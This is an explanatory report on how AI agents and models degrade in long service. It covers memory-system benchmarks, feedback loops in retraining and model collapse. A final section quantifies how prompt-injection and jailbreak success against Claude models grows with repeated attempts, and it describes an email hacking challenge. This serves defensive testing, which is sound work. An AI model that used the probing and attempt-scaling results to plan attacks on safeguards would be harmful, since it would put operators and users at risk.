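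Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems with GPT and Claude models. Two search an index of past conversation, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Three put the whole memory into the prompt, and five use a language model to turn the dialogue into short entries that the agent can search. The benchmark gives a separate score for each of four mechanisms of decline, and lower scores are better.

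Compression loses facts as the memory is written and rewritten, as when the summary dropped VelvetEssence. Its score is the share of facts whose value no longer appears anywhere in the memory at session 50. Interference occurs when a fact is still in memory but similar entries crowd it out. Its score is the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts still in memory. Revision concerns details that have changed, and its score is the share of those details for which the agent gives a version other than the current one.

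Maintenance loss is caused by work on the system itself. At session 30, the test replaces the model that writes the memory. The score is the difference between this run and an otherwise identical one that keeps the old model in how many of the facts stored at session 8 remain at session 50.

### No memory system won on everything

The table gives the losses of six of the ten systems with gpt-6-luna, in percent or percentage points.

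| System | What it keeps | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Every exchange, word for word | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| MemoryOS | Conversation pages, topic summaries and a user profile | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| Consolidating | The latest session, plus a summary of older ones | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |
| Summarize | One summary, rewritten after each session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
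| Self-managed | A notebook that the model edits | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| SimpleMem | Short entries that the model extracts | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |

Consolidating had the lowest revision loss of all ten systems and the highest compression loss. It kept track of the latest coworking space but forgot almost everything the user had said only once. MemoryOS lost no facts, but it answered with an outdated version 85% of the time. The summaries in Summarize and Consolidating were limited to 2% of the word count of the history they replaced, so a looser limit might reduce their losses.

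Zhu and colleagues conclude that no system dominates, and their table supports this, though SimpleMem comes close. When the model writes the memory, the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of design. With Claude Haiku 5.5, neither SimpleMem nor the notebook lost more than 6% on any mechanism, but with the older gpt-4o-mini, the notebook lost 76% of the facts.

A better model helps much less when it reads only search results than when it reads the whole history. On questions about single facts at session 50, Naive RAG was right 58% of the time with gpt-4o-mini and 62% with gpt-6-luna. With the whole history in the prompt and no memory system, gpt-4o-mini was right 8% of the time and gpt-6-luna 94%. An operator whose agent has a short history should therefore start by testing the simplest option, which is to put the whole history in the prompt.

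Models get some questions wrong even when they can read the full history. When gpt-6-luna had the full history of 200-session timelines and was asked about details that had gone through 30 versions, it named the current version 83% of the time but gave the right number of versions only 6% of the time. An agent that must keep a count, such as how many refunds a customer has had, therefore needs a counter in a database.

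### Replacing the model at session 30

The replacement changed only the model that writes the memory. The stored text carried over, and the old model still answered the questions. When gpt-4o-mini replaced gpt-6-luna as the writer of a notebook, the notebook lost 18 percentage points more of the facts than it did without the change. When gpt-6-luna replaced gpt-4o-mini, the notebook retained 21 points more. Results for the RAG systems and the systems that search short entries changed by at most three points.

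A newer model can also make things worse. In the Consolidating system, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5 caused a 64-point loss. Haiku 5.5 had also lost more facts when it ran this system from the start, at 88% compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5. So a test before a model swap should include the memory that the new model will take over. The near-zero maintenance loss for Consolidating with gpt-6-luna doesn't show robustness, because hardly any facts were left to lose.

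Results vary widely around these averages. The average loss of 18 points has a standard deviation of 25 points across 18 timelines, so an operator can't use it to predict how a swap would affect a particular notebook.

### Finding the stage at fault

To find out where a memory system fails, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions. The first is normal operation, with accuracy A₁. In the second, perfect retrieval, the test fetches every relevant item from the agent's own store, including the rivals, and accuracy is A₂. In the third, perfect context, the model receives the original statements from the conversation, again with the rivals, and accuracy is A₃. The loss then divides into three parts:

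reading loss = A₂ − A₁
writing loss = A₃ − A₂
use loss = 1 − A₃

Suppose an agent scores 60% in normal operation, 70% with perfect retrieval and 95% with perfect context. It loses 10 points in reading, 25 in writing and 5 in use. Better search could recover at most 10 points, so the operator should first change what the agent writes to memory.

If the whole memory is already in the prompt, there is no search to replace, so the test checks whether the right value appears in the memory text. A wrong answer counts as a writing loss if the value is absent and as a reading loss if it is present. Zhu and colleagues present the results as a guide to where repairs should start, since the method can't prove that a stage caused the loss.

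When asked which bank the user's budget app works with, six of the seven systems in this experiment gave the same wrong answer for different reasons. The user's app, PennyTrack, connects to ZephyrBank, but the six systems answered StarlingBank, which connects to CoinWatch, a tracker belonging to someone called Alex. Perfect retrieval corrected three of them, including Naive RAG, whose search had found both banks but not the statements showing that StarlingBank was connected to Alex's app. The other three needed perfect context. One of these, Mem0, had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was, so no search could have recovered that information.

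The use loss is probably an underestimate, because perfect context contains only the relevant statements, whereas an agent normally reads them among other material. With perfect context, gpt-6-luna answered at most 3% of questions incorrectly at session 50. When Zhu and colleagues mixed the same statements into the material the agent had actually seen, the error rate rose to 20% for Mem0 but stayed at 2% for Naive RAG.

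### Why the answers hide the loss

As competing values accumulated in Naive RAG, gpt-4o-mini rarely said that it didn't know and increasingly gave somebody else's value, such as "StarlingBank", which looks like a good answer. The test may exaggerate this because it required a bare name or number. Still, an operator who watches for refusals or garbled replies would miss such errors. To catch them, the operator has to plant known facts and ask for them again months later.

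Direct questions overstate how well an agent's memory works. For example, "Who is my current nutritionist?" contains the words needed to search for the answer. In practice, the user is more likely to ask for an email to the nutritionist about next month's meal plan, and the agent must work out that it needs to look up a name. Zhu and colleagues rewrote their questions as requests of this kind, keeping only those that a model could fulfil when given the evidence. Accuracy was lower than on the direct questions in every system they tested this way, from the earliest sessions on. Systems that searched their memory more often failed to find the detail they needed, while those with the whole memory in the prompt more often overlooked it when writing. Most of the failed replies looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

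AgingBench can compare designs, but it can't forecast how fast a real agent will decline. Its conversations are synthetic, and its 50-session timelines contain as much competing material as Zhu and colleagues put into 200 sessions. Most of the models tested are small. The rule-based scoring is reliable, with a recheck finding scoring errors in about 0.3% of answers, but it mostly tests names and numbers, so it can't show whether an agent remembers, for example, why a team rejected a design. Nobody has yet checked the four mechanisms against records from deployed agents.

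### How mistakes spread through stored experience

Many agents also store their past work and use it as examples for similar tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored work is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake, and the new record can lead to further mistakes. Unlike self-conditioning, this carries errors from one task to the next. Experience-following would also help an attacker who managed to insert a false record.

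Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies network attacks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly under different storage rules.

| What the agent kept | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
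| Everything it did | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, minus records that led to poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Storing everything led to worse results than learning nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of the agents. Xiong and colleagues tested whether errors in the records were to blame by rerunning the driving tests with each stored example's output replaced by the correct path. The performance gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on a language model's approval, but it closed when the agent stored only work that had passed the strict check.

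The last row of the table adds a deletion rule. Once a record has served as an example about five times, the system deletes it if the tasks it was used for went badly on average. This works only if the system can tell which tasks went badly. When a language model made that judgement, the rule removed useful records and cut accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. A simpler rule deletes records the agent has rarely retrieved. Combined with the strict check, it shrank the health-record agent's memory from 1,012 entries to 302 with no loss of accuracy.

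The strict check simulated a human reviewer by using known answers. An operator without those answers would have to pay reviewers or wait for outcomes, as the fraud filter's operator does. Even a verified record can mislead later. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a stored experience may not be useful now, even if it is relevant and worked before, because its actions may assume conditions that no longer hold.

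### Whether to store records or lessons

Many systems store short lessons that the model draws from full records, instead of the records themselves. The model can draw the wrong lesson. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes agents that attributed their failures to irrelevant or nonexistent causes, though stronger models generally made fewer such errors.

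Deleting a wrong lesson from an agent's memory may not get rid of it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a lesson shapes what the agent does, the agent stores a record of what it did, and the model later infers the same lesson from that record. Their evidence is an association between earlier and later lessons, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. An operator who deletes a bad lesson should still look for records of work it influenced.

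Repeatedly rewriting an agent's lessons can make them less useful, even when every lesson comes from a correct solution. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles that it always solved without a memory. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, a test of inferring visual rules. The researchers gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved about 53% of the puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

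In a longer test, Zhang and colleagues separated the causes. GPT-5.4 reached 43.2% after 400 steps with the usual rewriting. It reached 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, and 70.0% when it could only add lessons without seeing the earlier ones. It reached 76.6% when it kept the original records and wrote no lessons.

Wang and colleagues propose a compromise called Anti-Persistence, in which the agent keeps its records, writes guidance for the current task when past results suggest it will help, and discards the guidance afterwards. They compared it with seven other methods on three benchmarks with three models, and it had the highest success rate in seven of the nine benchmark-model combinations. Storing only records also beat storing only lessons in seven of the nine.

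For now, it is safer to keep the original records so that the operator can discard and rebuild any lessons that turn out to be wrong. But as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that runs for years will eventually have to compress those records.

A short trial can favour the wrong design, because lessons often help at first. *Hippo* (2026), which proposes a way to revise and merge memories, reports that agents using the existing methods it tested improved as memory grew, then did worse than the same agent without memory. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they let a coding agent manage its own memory. With GPT-5.5, accuracy was 78% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% and dropped to 68% by step 400. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58% and then slipped to 48%, so the memory was still worth having. An operator should keep testing well after the scores stop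 rising, and compare the results with those of the same agent without memory.

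## Tracing how outputs return as inputs and training data

When an agent copies its own stored mistakes, its operator can at least inspect the feedback loop. Other loops run through customers, staff or the public web and leave no obvious record. An operator can find many of these loops before release by asking, for each of the system's outputs, who acts on it, what data that action creates or suppresses, and whether the data reach the next round of training.

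### Mapping the loops

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts the loops by what the decision changes: who turns up next time, what those people are like, what the system measures about them, how their cases turn out, or which cases enter the training set. A map for the invented fraud filter might look like this:

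| What the filter does | Who responds | Effect on the data | Effect on retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a payment | The customer, who disputes it if it was fraudulent | The outcome is known after 45 days | The case becomes a training example |
| Blocks a payment | The payment company, which refuses it | Nobody learns whether it was fraudulent | The case has no outcome to learn from |
| Blocks a genuine customer repeatedly | The customer, who switches to another card | Similar payments become rarer | The filter sees fewer such customers |
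| Adds the block to the account's history | Nobody | The next payment looks riskier | The filter learns from a history it helped to write |
| Blocks a thief | The thief, who tries another amount | Frauds look different | The filter learns the new pattern late |

The problem in the third row is the easiest to miss because the users it affects stop providing data when they leave. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that work badly for non-native speakers, who then stop using them. The new training data come mostly from native speakers, so the assistants may get even worse for non-native speakers.

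For an agent, the map also needs rows for memory and for the files the agent edits, since these can return an output as an input within minutes. It needs a row for users' ratings if the developer trains on them. The map should also record what people did in response to each output. For example, a lender that charges risky borrowers more interest makes them more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) suggests predicting the risk of default at a given interest rate, which the lender can do only if it stored the rate.

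### Blocked payments have no outcome

Suppose a fraud filter screens 100,000 payments a day. It blocks 600, of which 400 are fraudulent and 200 are genuine, and passes the rest, including 100 frauds. Disputes will reveal those 100 frauds, but the operator has no comparable count of the 200 genuine payments mistakenly blocked, so it doesn't know that a third of the blocks are wrong.

At the next retraining, the operator must decide what to do with the blocked payments. If it leaves them out, the fraud rate in the new data drops from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the kinds of fraud the filter catches best disappear from it. Once older examples of those frauds are gone too, a new version may let them through, and the operator will find out from disputes 45 days later. If the operator instead labels every blocked payment as fraud, the 200 legitimate payments blocked by mistake each day count as correct blocks,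 and no dispute will correct the labels. Lenders and employers have the same problem, because they see outcomes only for the borrowers and workers they accept.

### A runaway loop in simulated policing

Missing outcomes can become the main influence on what a system learns. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) show this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with a model of one police officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes recorded there so far, and records any crime found. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, a fair division would send the officer to B on about 52% of days. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of visits to B instead tends to 100%.

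An area's records grow with the number of police visits as well as with its crime rate, so an early lead in records brings more visits, which bring more records. Even if the crime rates are identical, the visits settle at a random split rather than an even one, with odds that depend only on the records at the start.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Based on those rates, 56.7% of the police should have gone to the first area, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. Residents' crime reports dampen the loop because they come from both areas wherever the police go. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper gives the first area about 60% of the police.

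The remedy is to give less weight to records from places the police visit often. If the officer spends 90% of days in A, the system discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. In the simulations, the split then moved towards the true rates. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a closely related method from survey statistics, keeps every record and divides it by the probability of collecting it. All of this assumes that police and residents report crime at its true rate in each area. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reports are skewed and that their remedy might then fail.

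### Letting a random share through

The fraud filter's operator can't use weights alone, because the probability of learning a blocked payment's outcome is zero. The operator can make that probability positive by letting through a small random share of the payments the filter would have blocked.

If the operator lets through 2% of the payments it would otherwise refuse, that is 12 a day, of which about eight are frauds. This adds 8% to the 100 frauds a day that the filter already misses. If the average fraud costs $80, the information costs $640 a day, or about $19,000 a month. The operator recovers a little of this from the four genuine payments a day that it no longer refuses.

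In training, each of these payments gets a weight of 50, since it represents 50 that the filter would have blocked. A month's sample contains about 360 payments. When their outcomes arrive, the operator can estimate the share of wrongful blocks to within about five percentage points. The sample is much less informative about rare cases. A merchant that accounts for 1% of the blocks will appear three or four times, and one unusual payment with a weight of 50 could distort the filter's training on that merchant.

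The operator can reduce the cost by choosing large payments less often, for example with a probability of 0.2% and a weight of 500, as long as it records the probability and never sets it to zero. The choice has to be random, because if staff pick payments that look harmless, they learn only about that kind of payment. The operator also needs to limit repeated attempts, or a thief can keep trying until a payment goes through by chance.

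### When repeated retraining settles down

If a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, feedback remains even when every outcome is known. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and examine what happens when an operator keeps retraining on data that its latest model helped to produce.

Suppose a video platform predicts how many minutes visitors will spend on a video. They would spend μ = 10 minutes on average if the prediction had no influence. The platform promotes videos with high predictions, and each predicted minute adds ε minutes to the real average. If every retraining sets the prediction θ to the latest average, then

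θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t)

With ε = 0.5 and a first prediction of 10, the next predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they converge to μ/(1 − ε) = 20. With ε = 1.1 the next predictions are 21, 33.1 and 46.4, and they pass 180 after ten retrainings. In practice something such as the length of the video would stop the growth, but by then the prediction would have little to do with what visitors wanted.

Perdomo and colleagues generalise this to models with many parameters. They call the data ε-sensitive if moving the model's parameters by a distance d changes the distribution of the data by at most εd. They measure the change by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

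ε < γ/β

where γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast its gradient changes with the model or the data. For squared error γ equals β, so the condition in the video example is ε < 1. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions fails. Suppose an outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, much as a navigation app might alternate between roads if every driver took the one it listed as fastest. Neural networks generally violate the curvature assumption, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) derives a similar condition on a network's predictions instead of its parameters.

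### Stable does not mean best

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces. The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. In one version of their example, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the coin then lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The model is stable at θ = 0.25, where it predicts heads with probability 0.75 and the coin lands heads 75% of the time.

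The optimal model predicts 83%, but the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model. The exaggerated prediction makes the coin less random, which lowers the error by more than the wrong probability raises it. Similarly, a lender could make its predictions more accurate by pushing doubtful borrowers into default, so the model with the lowest loss may still be a bad choice.

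Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the stable model and the optimal one is at most proportional to ε, which measures how strongly the data respond to the deployed model. The two models are therefore close when that response is weak. Stability is also much easier to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an operator can test for stability with data from the current model, while finding the optimum requires knowing how the world would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

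### What retraining relies on when feedback is strong

The condition on ε doesn't cover models with a large influence, such as many recommendation systems. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) divides an outcome into a part that depends on the deployed model and a part that doesn't, called the stable signal. In the video example, the stable signal is the 10 minutes that visitors would spend anyway. Hardt proves that retraining comes to rank items by the stable signal even when the model's influence is much larger, provided the operator limits the size of the predictions.

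One way to do this is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. A penalty of strength δ divides each update by 1 + δ. With ε = 1.1 and δ = 0.5, the update becomes

θ(t+1) = (10 + 1.1θ(t)) / 1.5

which converges to 25 instead of growing without limit. A second video with a stable signal of 5 converges to 12.5, so the two end up in the right order even if the platform first ranked them the other way round. The order is all that the operator can rely on, because 25 minutes is neither what people would watch without promotion nor what they watch with it. Rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining also preserves the order.

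Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on a platform's display ranking and 10% on the quality of the item, and concludes that retraining eventually settles on quality. Each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing nine-tenths of the original error takes 22 retrainings, or almost two years for a platform that retrains monthly.

The ranking can also be wrong if promotion helps some items more than others. A video with a stable signal of 10 and ε = 0.5 settles at 20, while one with a signal of 8 and ε = 0.7 settles at about 27. A stable signal is only something the model doesn't influence, so it could include the clicks that a misleading title attracts wherever it appears.

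Hardt's results are theorems without experiments, and they require every kind of item to keep appearing in the training data. Blocked payments do not appear there, which is another reason to let some through. The policing model without residents' reports has no stable signal, because an area's recorded crimes always depend on how often the police go there.

The three successive versions of a model that show whether it is settling can also be used to estimate ε. In the first video example, the prediction rises by 5 and then by 2.5, and the ratio of the second rise to the first, 0.5, is ε. With a penalty, the operator multiplies this ratio by 1 + δ to get ε. Hardt warns that this method no longer works if the environment changes between versions for other reasons. For feedback too strong or abrupt for ordinary retraining to settle, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model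 Deployments* (2026) describes another kind of stability, in which the operator uses a random mixture of several models.

### Which loops dampen errors

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One predicts death, and a high score may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes the prediction come true. The other predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, and a high score leads to follow-up care that may prevent the return. The first loop is self-fulfilling, like a positive ε in the video example, and the second is self-negating, like a negative ε.

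The sign and size of ε determine what happens to an error. At ε = 0.5, an error in one version of the video model halves with each retraining, but a permanent error in the data shifts the stable prediction by twice its size. If the video player always counts one minute too many, the stable prediction rises from 20 to 22 minutes. At ε = −0.5, the same fault raises the stable prediction by only two-thirds of a minute. A self-negating loop can still be unstable. At ε = −1.1, the predictions swing up and down by ever larger amounts.

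Self-negating loops can also cause errors in a retrained model. If follow-up care works, the patients who received it look low-risk in the new data, and the next model may recommend withdrawing that care. The hospital can avoid this by recording who received the care and accounting for it in training.

Pagan and colleagues simulated both kinds of effect on a recommendation platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In one simulation, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from the larger group. The group with less interest in the recommended item shrank from 504 users to 89. In another, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest, but each recommendation brought accurate new information, and the underestimate disappeared. Both simulations settled into a stable state, so a stable loop may still have done harm.

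For each row of the map, it helps to ask whether a wrong decision produces the data that would expose it. When the fraud filter passes a fraudulent payment, the customer complains and the next version can learn from the mistake, but when it blocks a genuine payment, there is no outcome to show that the payment was genuine. Ordinary retraining therefore tends to correct missed frauds but not wrongful blocks.

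### Models trained on model output

Generative models can learn from their own output more directly. A company may fine-tune a support assistant on its past replies, and developers who collect text from the web also collect text that models wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that quality deteriorates when each generation of a model trains indiscriminately on the output of the last, which is known as model collapse. Rare content disappears first. If one document in 1,000 mentions some fact, and a model that reproduces this rate writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it, in which case a successor that trains only on those documents can't learn it.

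Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that such results mostly assume developers throw away the old data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories, and the next model trained either on that set alone or on that set together with all the earlier ones. When new stories replaced old ones, the error on unseen stories rose with each generation, and by the eighth a model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. The larger volume of data didn't explain this difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

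Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a sequence of linear models. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every generation adds the same expected squared error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, generation i contributes 1/i of the pool, so its random error shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total then stays below 1.65 times the error from the first generation, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

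The reply has limits. In its test with images of faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. In its language experiment, the original children's stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the result shows the value of keeping the first dataset, whether people or models wrote it.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result because they define collapse as error that keeps rising, and a model can stop improving without its error rising.

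Hardt's analysis adds a reason to keep collecting real data. If each training set is 10% real text and 90% text from the latest model, the gap between the model and the real distribution shrinks by a tenth per round. If the developer instead adds text in the same proportions to a pool each round and never discards any, the gap shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1), so the total number of rounds must grow about 1,000-fold to halve it. This suggests keeping the original real data but discarding old synthetic text. However, Hardt assumes unlimited samples, which leaves out the sampling errors that cause rare content to disappear.

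Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly refined this account. In *Author Correction* (2025), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues amended an assumption in the theoretical part of their paper. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stable training. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* reports a more hopeful result, that successive generations can settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading, though only in a simplified kind of network.

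It is much less clear whether collapse has affected recently released models. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, calls the published evidence "mixed". An operator who fine-tunes an assistant on its own logs can check for collapse more easily than a developer who trains on the web. The operator can label each stored reply with the version that wrote it, keep the original examples, and compare each new version with one trained without the assistant's replies.

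## Estimating what a persistent attacker can achieve

Besides the unintended harm that feedback loops can cause, a system that stays in service for months gives attackers a long time to look for errors on purpose. To estimate this risk before release, testers need to know how often an attack succeeds on the first attempt and how quickly the success rate rises with more attempts.

Attempts cost the attacker very little. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in 2026 in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. He paid $500 in model fees for the 6,000 attempts, or about eight cents each, while the senders paid almost nothing. Failed attempts also show the attacker what the system blocks. Once an input works, the attacker can use it again or share it until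 the operator notices and blocks it. The operator's main advantage is that repeated attempts leave traces in the logs.

### The early theory of probing

Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Each change to a message has some downside for the spammer, who makes the changes if the benefit of getting past the filter outweighs the downsides. They worked out the spammer's best strategy against a common type of filter, then built a filter that accounts for that strategy. In their experiments, the new filter did much better than the ordinary one. They assumed that each side knew everything about the other, but a real spammer rarely knows exactly how the filter works.

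In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied an attacker who can only send inputs and see which ones get through. The attacker wants to get an input past the classifier with the smallest possible change, or one not much larger. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, they proved that the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, so the attacker doesn't have to try every combination. If features are simply present or absent, the change found is guaranteed to be at most twice the smallest possible. For example, if a filter blocked payments by size alone, ten yes-or-no answers would locate a cut-off between $0 and $1,024 to the nearest dollar, since each answer can halve the range.

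These proofs cover simple classifiers that don't change while the attacker probes them. A language model is far more complicated and may respond differently to the same input each time. Testers therefore measure success within k attempts, which is the share of attack goals that an attacker reaches at least once in k tries.

### From one attempt to a hundred

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

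1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, show how well this works. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act for the attacker. The reported rates in the table are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

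| Attempts | Reported success | If all goals are equally vulnerable | If vulnerability follows a Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 28% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 65% |

The simple formula is roughly right at ten attempts but badly wrong at a hundred, because some goals are much harder to reach than others. In the extreme case, attacks on one goal in 20 would always succeed and attacks on the other 19 would always fail, so the success rate would stay at 5% however often the attacker tried. Opus 4.5 falls between that case and one where all goals are equally vulnerable.

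The last column assumes that each goal has its own q, drawn from a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average of q is α/(α + β). If the first j attempts at a goal have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

α / (α + β + j)

The column uses α = 0.4 and β = 8.1, which give a 4.7% chance of success on the first attempt, 2.2% on the next attempt after ten failures, and 0.4% after a hundred. This chance, the hazard rate, falls because the test mixes easy and hard goals, as in Zhao's analysis of agents' tasks. Each attempt has less than a 1% chance of success for about 40% of goals, and more than a 10% chance for 15% of them.

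Two parameters fitted to three published numbers can only illustrate the pattern. The numbers also probably include attacks by the user as well as hidden instructions. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 (the document that reports the model's tests) has one chart for injections in outside material and another that adds attacks by the user, and the 63% probably comes from the second. After correcting grading errors in the benchmark, Anthropic put the rate for hidden injections alone at 16.5% within 100 attempts. The attacks were also stronger than average, because the security company Gray Swan had selected ones that worked on several models.

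### Forecasting from a small test

Running thousands of attempts at every goal is expensive. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to forecast the result from a smaller test. The paper studies jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a harmful answer from the model, but the same statistics apply to other attacks.

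The tester makes n attempts at each goal and records how many succeed. A computer then finds the α and β that make these counts most likely. This is better than treating each observed rate as exact, since a goal that resisted ten attempts may still yield to the fiftieth. Finally, the tester takes the success rate within n attempts, Sₙ, and extrapolates to a larger number N:

S_N ≈ 1 − (1 − Sₙ)(n/N)^α

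An attacker who makes ten attempts a day at each goal for six months makes about 1,800 attempts per goal. With α = 0.4 and the 63% of goals broken at 100 attempts for Opus 4.5, the forecast share of goals broken is 1 − 0.37 × (100/1,800)^0.4, or about 88%. In this forecast, the share of goals still unbroken halves each time the number of attempts grows by a factor of 5.7.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (Their introduction gives the 1.66 figure as 1.25.) In simulations with 159 goals, 50 attempts per goal gave almost as good an estimate of α and β as 1,000 did. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that did worse with one attempt had overtaken the other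 by the fifteenth, so a single-attempt test can lead a tester to prepare for the wrong attack.

The forecast applies only to the attacker, model, grading method and set of goals in the test. It also depends on the hardest goals, and a short test reveals the least about those. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that the slow growth requires some goals with a q very close to zero. Without such goals, success rises faster: if each attempt at even the hardest goal has a 1% chance of success, fewer than 1% of goals should remain unachieved after 500 attempts. The paper reports this faster growth in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, under a strong attack, and the slower growth in a more capable model. The forecast can also be too high, because the Beta distribution implies that the attacker eventually achieves every goal. Some goals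 may be impossible, for example because the agent has no access to the data the attacker wants.

The formula also leaves out learning. It assumes that the attacker's thousandth attempt at a goal is no more likely to succeed than the first, and that the operator blocks nothing in the meantime. An operator can use it as a baseline for an attacker who keeps trying the same methods, then test separately with attackers who adapt.

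### Results by model, task and safeguard

Anthropic has published more such results than its competitors. When VentureBeat compared system cards in early 2026, only Anthropic's showed how success rates change with repeated attempts. Most of these tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by searching and learning from results.

In the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, the attacker's success rate varied widely with the agent's task. In coding, the attacker failed in every scenario, even with 200 attempts at each. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Adding separate classifiers that detect injections and warn the model lowered those figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

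Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 compares the model with Opus 4.8 on the same attacks. The table gives the results with thinking switched on. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Task and test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 | 2.09% | 15 |
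| | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
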